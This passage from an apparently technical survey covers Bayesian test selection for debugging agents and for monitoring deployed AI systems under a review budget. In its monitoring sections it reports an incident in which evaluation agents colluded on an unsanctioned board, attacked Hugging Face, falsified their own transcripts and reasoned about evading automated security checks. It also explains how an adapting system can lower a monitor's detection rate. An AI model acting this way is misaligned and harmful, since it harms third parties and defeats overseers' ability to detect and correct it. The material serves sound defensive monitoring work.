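| Luna 6 | 96.7% (2,000) | 98.2% (3,300) | 98.8% (55,000) |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% (5,000) | 99.1% (38,300) | 99.2% (73,500) |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% (1,700) | 99.9% (4,900) | 99.9% (32,200) |

Reading the code left very little information for the models to gain, so no test could help much. For Luna 6, the first 1,300 extra tokens raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and the next 51,700 raised it by another 0.6. When the tools were optional, the agents used the step-by-step debugger in at most 6.2% of attempts. They mostly ran short scripts or answered from the code.

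The programs were short and came with precise descriptions, and each fault consistently made the same test fail in the same way. An agent would probably learn less from reading the code of a large service whose failures depend on timing or load.

The value of a debugger also depends on how much information each command returns. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used an ordinary debugger for 29 rounds without making progress. Each command required a new call to the language model but showed only a fragment of the program's state. The paper's replacement debugger shows a whole function call at once, with its inputs, each change it makes and the value it returns, so the agent learns more from a test for the same number of model calls. Adding it to two existing agents increased the number of problems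 they solved by 6.2% to 18.5%.

### From finding the fault to repairing it

In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) tested whether repair agents fix more bugs when they receive a list of suspicious code locations before starting work. They gave the output of six fault-finding methods to agents based on three models, using 500 reported problems in Python projects and 854 bugs in Java programs. The agents made 16,248 repair attempts, including attempts without a list.

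The lists didn't help overall. The repair rate fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of method and model, by at most 4.45 percentage points, and rose by 0.4 points in the other. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the lists may have had no real effect on the overall rate.

One explanation is that the agents hardly needed the information. In 89% to 99% of cases, agents without a list still opened a file that the official fix had changed. With a list, they opened one up to two steps sooner on average. Accurate locations reduced the tokens used for repair by as much as 39.2%, but producing the list often took more tokens than it saved.

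Wrong lists may also have done harm, like a prior that puts most of its probability in the wrong place. OrcaLoca, one of the six methods, listed no correct location for 106 of the Python problems when it ran with GPT-5.6 Luna. The repair rate on those problems was 60% without the list and 48% with it.

Shi and colleagues found that the bug's location was more useful when the bug report contained few clues about where to look, and that an explanation of the cause could help further. This suggests that a debugging agent should choose tests for what they reveal about the cause and the repair as well as the faulty line.

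### Diagnosing test failures at Google

Google runs a debugging tool called Auto-Diagnose on a much larger scale. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes how it explains failures of *integration tests*, which check whether several programs work together. A failing test produces a median of 16 log files and 2,801 lines. Auto-Diagnose merges the logs chronologically and asks a language model to find the cause and quote the most relevant lines.

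Three experts checked the tool's answers on 71 real failures from 39 teams and judged 64 (90%) correct. The standard was fairly generous, because an answer counted as correct if either the conclusion or one of the quoted lines gave accurate context for the cause. Google then put the tool into general use, where it analysed 52,635 distinct tests and typically posted its answer within a minute.

In all seven wrong answers, a program had crashed and its logs had not been saved properly. More reasoning about the remaining logs could not have made up for that. Auto-Diagnose only reads the logs it receives, but an agent that could choose tests might have rerun the failing test with better logging.

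None of these eight studies tested information-gain selection on intermittent software faults. Google's tool handles tests that run in isolated environments, which Google uses partly because they make failures easier to reproduce. In the closest evidence, from searching for faulty code changes, Henderson and colleagues found no measurable benefit from an approximate information-gain rule over dividing the probability evenly. But dividing the probability evenly is already a good strategy for an ordered list, and an agent facing unrelated causes and tests that need very different amounts of resources has no equally simple rule to use. For now, the argument for using the loop in debugging rests on the arithmetic and on results from games and biology.

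### A cause missing from the list

The loop can only find causes that the agent has listed. Suppose some checkouts fail because the service opens too few network connections at busy times, so some requests wait too long to reach the payment provider. The log search finds no pattern, because the shortage affects every server. The replay produces no failures, because the copy isn't busy. The trace shows that the failed requests were all waiting for the payment provider, which makes the provider look responsible. The agent's probability that the payment provider is at fault rises from 20% to 27%, then 67%, then 98%, although the provider is working normally.

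The agent could reserve 10% of its probability for "something else" and treat every result of a test as equally likely if that is the cause. This helps when the results fit none of the listed causes. If the log search pointed to a single server but the replay also failed on a healthy machine, the probability of "something else" would rise from 10% to 50%. With the missing connections, it would fall to 4%, because the results fit the payment provider well.

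BED-LLM generates new hypotheses on each turn, so a missing cause can still enter the list later, but only if the model can generate it. The agent should also check that the repair works. If the shop switched to another payment provider and the failures continued at 2%, there would be a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next 150 requests.

### Likelihoods that are too confident

Even with a complete list, the agent's predictions about its tests may be wrong. Suppose the timing bug mostly appears under heavy load, so the replay would detect it only 30% of the time, not the 87% the agent expects. After the log search and a clean replay, the agent would give the timing bug a probability of 18%, when the correct figure is 54%. It would then investigate the payment provider, even though the timing bug was still the most likely cause.

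Language models seem prone to this kind of error. Igoe and colleagues compared how much each model changed its estimates after a result with how much change the outcomes justified. On their scale, a score of 1 means the changes are the right size on average, and a lower score means they are too large. At 0.5, for example, a model treats evidence as 100 to 1 when it should count as about 10 to 1. Every model scored below 1, from 0.13 for an untrained version of Qwen3 to 0.89 for a version of Ibis0, with the commercial models in between.

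An agent that overreacts to test results will reach its stopping threshold too early. Engineers could correct its likelihoods by comparing the results it predicted for each test in past incidents with the actual results. They would need enough incidents with a known cause, and the correction might not carry over to a new kind of fault.

### Tests that change the system

The calculation for the checkout assumes that a test doesn't change the service, but many debugging steps do. Detailed tracing slows a program down, which can make a timing bug disappear while the trace is running. Restarting a server erases its memory, which may have held the best evidence about the fault.

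A test that also repairs the fault can be hard to interpret. Suppose the agent rolls the checkout back to the previous release, which also restarts all 50 servers, and the next 150 requests all succeed. This would happen only 5% of the time if the fault were still there, which suggests that the rollback removed it. But if a restart temporarily fixes the faulty server, the 150 successes are just as likely whether the cause was the release or the server, so they don't help the agent decide between them.

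To handle such tests correctly, the agent would have to predict results for the system's state at the time of the test and track how the test changes that state. It would also have to plan ahead, because a greedy strategy doesn't account for the evidence a test destroys. A simpler precaution is to save the logs and memory contents first, use a copy of the service where possible, and leave restarts until the other tests have run. If customers are losing orders in the meantime, though, the shop may prefer to restart immediately and accept learning less about the cause.

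## Monitoring a deployed AI system with a limited review budget

Debugging starts from a known failure, whereas people monitoring a deployed AI system first have to find its failures among far more records than they can read.

In an invented but realistic example, a system produces a million records a day, each a conversation or an agent's run, and ten of them contain something serious. An inexpensive automatic monitor checks every record, with a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. It flags about 10,009 records, nine of which are serious. The team has a *review budget* of 200 records a day, which is the number that people can examine. If they pick 200 flagged records at random, they find 200 × 9 / 10,009 = 0.18 serious cases a day on average, or one every five or six days. Without the monitor, they would find one every 500 days.

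### Sorting the flagged records

The simplest improvement is to prioritize the flags. Most monitors produce a score, so the team can review the highest-scoring flags first. A second monitor can also recheck everything the first one flagged. The table shows what the team would find in 200 reviews under different assumptions.

| Records that the team reviews | Serious cases found per day |
|---|---|
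| Random records | 0.002 |
| Random flagged records | 0.18 |
| Random picks from the 505 highest scores, if these include 5 serious cases | 2.0 |
| Records that two monitors flag, if their errors are independent | 8.1 |
| The same, if the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 0.32 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 25, although the second monitor catches 90% of the serious cases in both. If the two monitors' errors are independent, only about 108 records remain after the second check and the team can read them all, but about 5,000 remain if the errors are shared. Two monitors that read the same text will often make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist's questions about poisons, so the team has to measure how much their errors overlap before relying on a second check.

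### Choosing reviews to find the most failures

Sorting uses only what the monitors report. Active search, which aims to find as many targets as possible, also uses the results of earlier reviews. It needs a model that updates the probability of every unread record after each review. Garnett and colleagues used a simple one based on similar records, or neighbours:

P(target) = (γ + confirmed neighbours) / (1 + reviewed neighbours).

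Here γ is the probability that a record with no reviewed neighbours is a failure. For the flagged records, it would be 0.0009. The probability falls to 0.00045 after one neighbour is found harmless and rises to 0.5 after one is confirmed as a failure. An increase that large is reasonable only if failures cluster tightly, so a monitoring team would probably want a model whose estimates change less after a single review.

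Garnett and colleagues tested the method on 38,079 scientific papers, of which 2,198 came from the machine learning conference NIPS. Starting from one known NIPS paper, the search had 500 queries to find as many others as possible. It found 167 on average when it always queried the paper most likely to be from NIPS, 180 when it looked two steps ahead and 187 when it looked three steps ahead. Random queries would have found about 29. But about one paper in 17 was a target, compared with one in 1,100 flagged records here, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on failures this rare.

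Looking ahead quickly becomes too slow. Choosing a single query three steps ahead took 15 seconds after Garnett and colleagues found a way to discard hopeless candidates, and would have taken about 146 days without it. In 2017 Jiang and colleagues proposed a shortcut, *efficient nonmyopic search*, which *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) describes. It pretends that after the next review, the team will choose all its remaining reviews at once. The best batch is then simply the likeliest records, so with ℓ reviews left, the value of reviewing record x is

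value(x) = P(x) + average over the two possible results of (the sum of the ℓ − 1 highest probabilities after that result).

Suppose 200 flagged records each have an independent 1% probability of being serious. Another 60 records are nearly identical, with a 0.1% probability that all of them are serious and a 99.9% probability that none is. Each of the 200 is more likely to be serious than any record in the group, but if one record in the group turns out to be serious, the other 59 are too. With 200 reviews left, the rule calculates 2.05 expected finds from trying a record in the group first, against 2.00 from ignoring the group. Trying the group is worthwhile as long as at least 11 reviews remain. With ten or fewer, too few reviews would be left to benefit enough from a find in the group, so the rule picks from the 200. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials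 discovery* notes that the reward for exploring falls in the same way under the optimal policy.

The shortcut still takes a lot of computation, because the program has to update all the probabilities for both possible results of every candidate review. Without further optimization, each choice takes about 200 million updates for 10,009 records and two trillion for a million records. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* trains a neural network to imitate the rule's choices to avoid repeating these calculations.

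Counting every find equally may also be the wrong aim. Sixty copies of one failure matter if each one harmed a customer, but an engineer who wants to know what can go wrong learns little from the last fifty. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) gives more credit for finds in classes with few finds so far. For example, if n finds of one kind were worth log₂(1 + n), 60 copies of one failure would be worth slightly less than six different failures.

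### Following up a confirmed case

Suppose a reviewer confirms one of the nine serious flagged cases, and a program retrieves the 100 flagged records most similar to it. If five of the other eight serious cases are among them, reviewing all 100 finds five failures. Finding five through random reviews would take about 28 days at 200 reviews a day. If the failures have nothing in common, the 100 records contain 0.08 serious cases on average, no more than any other 100 flagged records.

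The team can find out which situation it is in as it reviews records. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the 100 records contain five serious cases. If it reviews 40 of them in random order and finds none, that probability falls to about 7%, and it should use the other 60 reviews elsewhere.

Following up on known cases doesn't help the team find the first one. Reviewing 200 random flagged records a day, the team would take five or six days to find a case. A user's complaint or a failure from pre-release testing can provide a starting point sooner, but the search then finds more of the kind of failure the team already knew about. Searching by similarity also can't find a failure whose harmful part looks different every time.

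### Checking many records at once

Another way to stretch the budget is to test many records together. Ma, Garnett and Schneider (2016), in *Active Search for Sparse Signals with Region Sensing*, studied this for searchers such as a flying robot with a radiation sensor, which covers more ground from higher up but gets a weaker signal from any one spot. If a target measured alone stands out from the noise by μ standard deviations, then in a region of a points it stands out by

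μ / √a.

A larger region is more likely to contain the target but is harder to read. The algorithm chooses the region with the largest expected information gain. When there is only one target, it only has to compare one region of each size, the one whose probability of containing the target is closest to one half.

Ma and colleagues also proved that when the points lie along a line and each region is an unbroken stretch, choosing all the regions in advance improves on scanning point by point by at most a constant factor, however strong the signal. A stretch distinguishes two neighbouring points only if one of its ends falls between them. Each stretch therefore distinguishes at most two neighbouring pairs, and distinguishing all n points takes about n/2 stretches. A searcher who chooses regions adaptively avoids this limit by using each result to decide where to place the next stretch. A monitoring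 team can pool any records it likes, so the limit need not apply to logs.

A single call to a large language model could check a pool of 50 short log records and flag the pool if any record looks serious. The 10,009 flagged records would fill about 200 pools. If the model flags 90% of pools that contain a serious case and 5% of the others, about 18 pools remain, with about 880 records and eight of the nine serious cases. Reviewing 200 of those records a day would find about 1.8 serious cases, ten times as many as before. The gain depends on the model's error rates for whole pools, which could be much higher than for single records.

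Another kind of pooled check averages the monitor's scores over a group, such as all the sessions that used a certain tool. The same square-root rule applies. If a serious record scores 5 standard deviations above normal, one such record in a group of 100 raises the group's average by only half of the average's own standard deviation. Ten such records raise it by 5 of those standard deviations. Averages are therefore much better at revealing a group with many failures than at finding a single failure.

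A team can also use single records to find groups with high failure rates. *Active Area Search via Bayesian Quadrature* (Ma, Garnett and Schneider, 2014) considers a small boat that takes noisy water samples to find polluted stretches of a river. The method reports a stretch once the average pollution there is likely enough to exceed a limit, and it chooses each new sample to maximize the expected number of stretches it can report. A team could use the same method to find which customers, tools or model versions have too high a failure rate, without having to decide whether any single suspicious record was a fluke.

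### Faults that begin partway through

The methods so far treat the failures as fixed, but an update or a new kind of task can introduce a fault at any time. *Change detection* watches a daily count for a lasting shift. A common method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up the excess over the normal level:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + flags today − normal level − allowance).

In the example, the daily number of flags varies by about 100 through chance alone. To detect a fault that adds 100 flags a day, the team sets the allowance to half that, 50, and raises an alarm when S passes 400. If the counts are normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once in 11 months, and the fault triggers an alarm after about eight days on average. A limit on each day's count, set to give equally few false alarms, would take about 25 days to detect the fault.

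An increase in rare failures is easy to miss in such a total. If serious cases doubled from ten to 20 a day, the monitor would flag only nine more records. But if all the new cases involved one tool that normally produces 100 flags a day, with a chance variation of 10, tracking that tool separately would reveal the change in about ten days. Tracking 100 counts separately would also produce more false alarms, one every three or four days. Real counts also change with weekends, new customers and changes to the monitor, so the team would need to adjust the normal level regularly.

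A team can also miss a rise in serious failures if it counts them together with minor ones. OpenAI looked back over a training run of a model that later attacked another company's systems. It found that the share of runs with any unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that the agents should not have shared, had risen sharply.

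### Reviews that stay random

All these methods send reviewers to records that look suspicious. In the example, the monitor misses one in ten serious cases, and reviewing flagged records can never reveal those missed cases or show that the monitor is getting worse. The team therefore has to review some records chosen at random from the full set.

Twenty random reviews a day won't find failures as rare as one in 100,000. If a year of reviews finds no failures among 7,300 random records, the upper bound from the rule of three is still about 410 serious cases a day. Random reviews can, however, catch a new and common fault that the monitor misses. If the fault affected 1% of all records, 20 random reviews a day would have a 94% chance of finding it within two weeks. Planting known failures among the records is a faster way to measure what the monitor misses, at least for the kinds of failure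 that the team thinks to plant.

Random reviews let the team estimate rates, provided it uses importance weights when some records were more likely to be chosen than others. The team should also review a few flagged records chosen at random, because the share of false alarms among the top-scoring records doesn't apply to flagged records as a whole.

### What OpenAI's monitors missed in July 2026

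In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, on agents that it had intended to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, lists three alerts:

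| Date | Alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Unusual network activity | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and a message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required. |
| 5 July | Failure of an internal service | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day. |

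The first two alerts were correct, and people investigated both before the attack. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication between agents. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. A better ranking of alerts would not have fixed it, because people had already reviewed the right ones. A search for similar records after 27 June might have shown how widely agents were cooperating, although the board they used for the attack did not exist until 8 July.

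OpenAI also had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but it had focused on the company's internal use of coding agents rather than research runs. Its detection probability was zero for records it never read, however well it worked on the others. OpenAI has since extended the monitor to training and evaluation runs, and says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident, and did not give a false-alarm rate.

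For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the staff on duty to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At 30 minutes each, the 10,009 flags in the example would take about 5,000 hours a day to review, so such a rule is workable only for a monitor with very few false alarms.

### How the investigators searched the agents' records

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes searching far more material than people could read: over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

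OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection favours agents that took part in the attack, and about 500 of the agents on the board did not. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set, that it had found with a simple text search for the board's name.

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read every transcript twelve times, looking for one kind of behaviour each time. The model listed relevant passages and rated them from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and random samples from every subcategory, then passed a small number on to the researchers. A monitoring team could combine ranked and random reviews in much the same way every day.

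An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. After follow-up work turned up examples, the investigators added a sweep for tampering, which led to at least 96 cases, about 7% of the transcripts. METR had often scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts to save time. At a rate of 7%, a random sample of ten would include no falsified transcripts almost half the time.

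The misbehaviour was strongly clustered. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. A team that knew this beforehand could have concentrated its reviews on agents with apparently impossible tasks.

To check how complete their transcripts were, the METR team drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and attributed six more to agents in their set. They concluded that those agents had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. With one untraced message in 100, the 95% upper confidence limit on the missing share is about 4.7%, so the sample alone supports "over 95%" but not much more. The sample also excludes agents that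 communicated only elsewhere.

METR acknowledges that its automated readers missed a large amount of data in one early figure, invented differences between two datasets, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators. A reader that shares the monitored system's blind spots makes the kind of correlated errors that ruined the second monitor in the earlier table.

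### Relying on a model to report its own failures

A monitoring team could also ask the system to report when something goes wrong. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) tested how three small open-weight models react to failures in a tool that nearly always works. The models made the same tool call repeatedly, and it failed at one of eight rates, from one in five to one in 10,000. Mao expected the models to explain failures at greater length as failures became rarer, until failures were so rare that the models stopped treating them as unusual.

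When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations grew to an average of 28.4 words at a failure rate of 5%, then settled at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. Their stated confidence rose unevenly, from about 53% at the highest failure rate to between 70% and 100% at the lowest rates. When Mao asked for explanations only at the end of a run, there was no sudden drop at any failure rate. The models also differed in whether they recognised the same failure as unusual, mainly when nobody had asked them to look for one.

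The evidence is limited. Word count is a crude measure of how seriously a model treats a failure, and none of the measures shows how often a model would report a failure correctly. In the main experiment, no actual failures occurred at the three lowest failure rates, so Mao had to force failures in a second experiment. The models were far smaller than those companies deploy as agents. The safest lesson is that a team should test its own reporting instructions, because the results varied so much with how Mao asked.

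### When the system reacts to the monitor

Unlike an aircraft wreck, an AI system may change its behaviour in response to a monitor. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' reasoning shows that they expected the ExploitGym scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents put a lot of effort into falsifying their records because they expected one.

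The two reports seem to differ on how far the tampering succeeded. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified tool results in the transcripts it received, though all were small, obvious tests. It could not rule out more successful tampering, because that might leave no trace in a transcript. METR also found that agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks but rarely about avoiding human reviewers.

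This means the detection probability is no longer fixed. Suppose the system in the invented example changes its behaviour so that the monitor catches only 30% of serious cases instead of 90%. The monitor then flags about 10,003 records a day instead of 10,009, a difference nobody would notice. The posterior also becomes misleading, because the team takes a lack of detected failures as evidence that nothing is wrong when it may be evidence that the system has adapted.

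Reviews at random times are harder to anticipate than reviews set by a fixed rule, and they don't depend on the monitor's flags. They can still fail if the record is false, so the team also needs records the system can't alter, such as network logs from a separate machine. OpenAI plans to add overlapping independent controls and hidden tripwires that raise an alarm when an agent touches something it has no reason to use.

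### Methods in use and methods still proposed

Companies already use automatic monitors that alert people, and OpenAI is extending its monitors to every run where a model has access to tools. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident used text searches, ranked sweeps by a language model and random tracing on real agent records. But the investigators already knew an attack had happened and roughly where to look, so their success doesn't show that the same methods would find an unknown failure during routine monitoring.

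Active search, planning ahead and pooled measurement have less support in this setting. Researchers have tested them on scientific papers, drug and materials data, satellite images and simulations, but neither OpenAI nor METR describes using them. Formal change detection also has less support here, since OpenAI's graphs of rising misbehaviour come from a review after the incident, not from an alarm during training. A team could test all of these methods with little effort on old records whose failures it already knows, by hiding the failure labels and counting how many failures each method finds in 200 reviews.

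## Assumptions, guarantees and checks

The searches described so far all rest on the same six assumptions. The example of the engineer with one faulty component among 100 is simple enough to show what happens when each assumption fails. Her diagnostic still has a 90% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm rate.

### What the searcher takes for granted

She assumes that the true fault is in her hypothesis space. Suppose the cause is instead a bad power supply, which makes component 17 set off the alarm half the time. She tests component 17 thirty times and gets 15 alarms. Each alarm multiplies the odds that component 17 is faulty by 18, and each silence divides them by 9.5, so the probability rises from 1% to 99.3%. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) describes how, more generally, when no hypothesis in the model is true, the posterior settles on the one whose predictions are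 closest to the real signals in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The forecasts for language models failed in a similar way when the test set lacked a whole kind of failure.

The observation model also has to be roughly right. If the diagnostic's false-alarm rate is really 15%, three alarms in a row justify a probability of 69%, but the engineer would calculate 98%. The odour searchers that misjudged the emission rate became overconfident for the same reason.

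When she combines repeated tests, she assumes that their errors are independent given whether the component is faulty. Suppose instead that 4% of healthy components always set off the alarm and the rest do so about 1% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but a second alarm raises the probability of a fault from 15% to only 17%. Independent errors would have raised it to 77%. The dead beacons of flight 447 caused the same kind of lasting error. Yong and Ozay point out in *Discrete State Estimation with Persistent Sensor Faults and Non-Persistent Noise* that repeating a test is wasted effort if its errors persist, but can be more useful than trying a new test if they vary.

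Bayes' rule gives old results as much weight as new ones, which is correct only if the fault stays in the same component. If it moves to another component once every 50 tests on average, the chance that it stayed in place for the last 50 tests is only 36%. The engineer can allow for this by shifting 2% of each component's probability to the others before every update. A system that reacts to the search is harder to model, because the chance of a silent test then depends on what the system has learned about the tests.

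At least one available test must also separate the remaining hypotheses. If two components produce the same signals in every test, their relative probabilities never change. A poor measure of information can lead to the same problem by favoring tests that don't separate the hypotheses, even when better tests exist. *Properties of using Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments* (2020) examines a measure that is popular because it is easy to compute. It scores a test by how sharply the predicted signal changes with the unknown quantities. Suppose someone wants to estimate the slope and intercept of a straight line and can take measurements anywhere between 0 and 1. The score is highest when every measurement is at 1, but those measurements can only be used to estimate the sum of the slope and the intercept.

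Finally, the information has to serve the searcher's goal. A searcher using infotaxis could locate the source without moving towards it, and an engineer can likewise run tests whose results wouldn't change the repair. This assumption also matters for the mathematical guarantees.

### When a greedy strategy is close to the best

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified a condition under which choosing one test at a time works well. A measure of progress is *adaptively submodular* if the expected benefit of a test can never grow as more results come in:

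Δ(test | results so far) ≥ Δ(test | those results and more).

Under this condition, tests have diminishing returns. It rules out tests that seem useless now but become valuable after another test. A searcher that looks only one step ahead would miss such tests.

For noise-free tests, the total probability of the hypotheses already ruled out is a measure of this kind. Golovin and colleagues show that the greedy strategy then requires, on average, at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as much testing as the best plan, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 100 equally likely components, this factor is 5.6. This is a worst-case limit, and a searcher who can split the remaining probability in half with every test does much better.

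Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, report that maximising expected information gain is still near-optimal with noisy tests if the errors are independent given what the searcher wants to know and the noise leaves enough difference between the possible signals. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) expresses the second condition as separability and gives examples where the greedy strategy fails to choose informative tests because separability is too low.

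### Why information gain can do badly

A small version of an example from Golovin and colleagues shows what goes wrong when errors share a hidden cause. An engineer has 16 components, numbered 0 to 15 in binary, and one is faulty. Her meter has four settings, one for each binary digit. Each setting shows whether the faulty component's number has a 1 in that position. But she thinks there is a 50% chance that she connected the meter backwards, which would reverse every reading. She can also check the connection on a known circuit, or open a single component to see for certain whether it is faulty.

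The best plan is to check the connection and then take four readings, which always finds the fault in five tests. A greedy searcher, who picks each test to maximise information about the faulty component, never starts this plan. A reading gives no such information while she doesn't know which way round the meter is, and neither does the connection check. Opening a component gives an expected 0.34 bits, so she opens them one after another and needs 8.4 tests on average. With 1,024 components she would need about 512 tests instead of 11.

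Golovin and colleagues prove that every greedy rule based only on the components' probabilities can fail in this way, including one that minimises the expected loss from the next decision. Their alternative is an *edge-cutting* criterion. It works as follows:

1. List every combination of fault and noise. Here there are 32, because each of the 16 components can go with either meter connection.
2. Draw an edge between any two combinations that name different components, and give it a weight equal to the product of their probabilities. Two combinations that differ only in the meter's connection get no edge, because the engineer doesn't need to tell them apart.
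3. For each test, work out how much edge weight its result would cut on average. A result cuts an edge when it rules out the combination at either end.
4. Run the test that cuts the most weight for its cost, then repeat until no edges remain.

| Next test | Expected information about the component | Average share of edge weight cut |
|---|---|---|
| Check the connection | 0 bits | 75% |
| Take one meter reading | 0 bits | 75% |
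| Open one component | 0.34 bits | 18% |

The connection check leaves 16 combinations, so only 120 of the original 480 edges remain. The criterion therefore counts progress that will help with the component later, and it takes five tests to find the fault.

Maximising information about all 32 combinations would also solve this problem, but it can waste tests in other problems. Suppose a service has 100 equally likely causes of failure, each with its own test. A restart fixes 99 of them, and the other one needs a new part. Testing for that exceptional cause is enough to choose the repair. A searcher who wants to identify the exact cause has no reason to prefer that test, and could need about 50 tests on average. Edge cutting selects that test first, because every edge connects the exceptional cause to one of the others.

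Edge cutting is guaranteed to have an average cost at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best plan, where p is now the probability of the least likely combination. For the 32 combinations, this limit is 7.9. Edge cutting is also guaranteed to reach the decision that the engineer would have made after running every available test, but that decision could still be wrong if the tests are noisy.

The limit is much looser when each test has its own random errors. With 20 tests that are each wrong 10% of the time, each component has over a million possible error patterns. For 100 components, the least likely combination of component and error pattern has a probability of 10⁻²², and the guaranteed factor is about 100.

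Golovin and colleagues tried a faster approximation in a simulated experiment to find which of four economic theories explained a person's choices between gambles. It did better than information gain when the theories' parameters were fixed, but slightly worse when they were uncertain. With fixed parameters, three other greedy rules did worse than choosing tests at random.

### Edge cutting with random errors

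If every result is possible under every cause, no result can cut an edge completely. A rule can instead multiply each edge's weight by the probabilities of the result under the two causes it connects, but Chen and colleagues show that this can reward noise. In their example, three causes have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, and the first two call for the same action. The rule would choose a coin flip over a perfect test for the first cause, because the flip would reduce the total weight by 0.18 on average and the test by only 0.112.

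Their method compares the probability of each result with that of the most likely result under the same cause, then subtracts the part of the score that comes from noise. The coin flip now scores zero, while the perfect test still scores 0.112. For tests with two possible results and known, independent errors, they prove a limit on the number of tests needed. This limit grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the highest error rate of any test. The factor is about 1.6 for an error rate of 10% and 25 for 40%.

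Yong and Ozay keep the ordinary greedy strategy and weaken the condition instead. They allow the benefit of a test to grow as results arrive, but by no more than a factor ζ. If the best plan uses T tests, a greedy searcher who runs L tests achieves at least

1 − e^(−L/(ζT))

of its expected reward. With ζ = 1 and the same number of tests, this is 63%. With ζ = 3 it is 28%, and the greedy searcher would need three times as many tests to get back to 63%. In their simulations of an aircraft's electrical system, the greedy strategy did as well as an exhaustive search and used much less computation, so the guarantee can be far more pessimistic than the results.

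### How chosen data can entrench a wrong model

All these guarantees compare one plan with another under the same prior and observation model. If the model is wrong, a strategy can be near-optimal under it and still collect misleading data.

Suppose an engineer believes that a service's response time rises in a straight line with load. The most informative places to measure a straight line are its two ends, so she tests at zero and full load and gets 0.1 and 2.1 seconds. Her model predicts 1.1 seconds at half load, but the actual response time stays at 0.1 seconds until the load reaches 90%. Further tests at the two ends make her more confident in the line and never reveal the bend, which a few tests at random loads would have shown.

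Rainforth and colleagues warn that a search can get stuck repeating similar tests. The posterior describes uncertainty within the model, but not the possibility that the model is wrong. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) finds that active learning bias is more likely when the model is wrong, and that assuming noisier observations reduces it.

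Data from active search can also be a poor guide to ordinary use. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) notes that actively chosen examples have a different distribution from the ones the system will meet later, and that this difference amplifies the errors of a wrong model. The paper proposes a selection rule that accounts for this difference. But *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) found that the rule did much worse than the alternatives in a simulated drug study with a wrong model.

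### Robust versions of information gain

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the choice of test as a game. The experimenter chooses how to test, and an imaginary opponent then replaces the assumed model with whichever nearby model makes the tests least informative. "Nearby" means within a set average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The experimenter wants the choice that yields the most information in this worst case. The solution also changes how she should update her probabilities:

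posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α, with α between 0 and 1.

In the 100-component example, α = 0.5 means two alarms count as much as one did before. Three alarms raise the probability of a fault to 44% instead of 98%, and the engineer needs six to reach 98%.

When α is close to 1, the robust score of a test is approximately its expected information gain minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the information gained. A test that reliably gives a little information can therefore score higher than one that usually gives none and occasionally gives a lot. Many tests for rare faults are of the second kind, so a cautious searcher could avoid the tests she needs most.

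The paper reports tests of the method on problems where the real data varied more than the model assumed. The standard posterior was badly overconfident, and lowering α improved its calibration. In a simulated comparison of two product versions, choosing tests with α = 0.115 reduced the typical error by 33% relative to the standard method. In a straight-line problem, the largest reduction was only 4%. The experimenter has to choose α before seeing the data, and a value that is too low makes the search needlessly slow.

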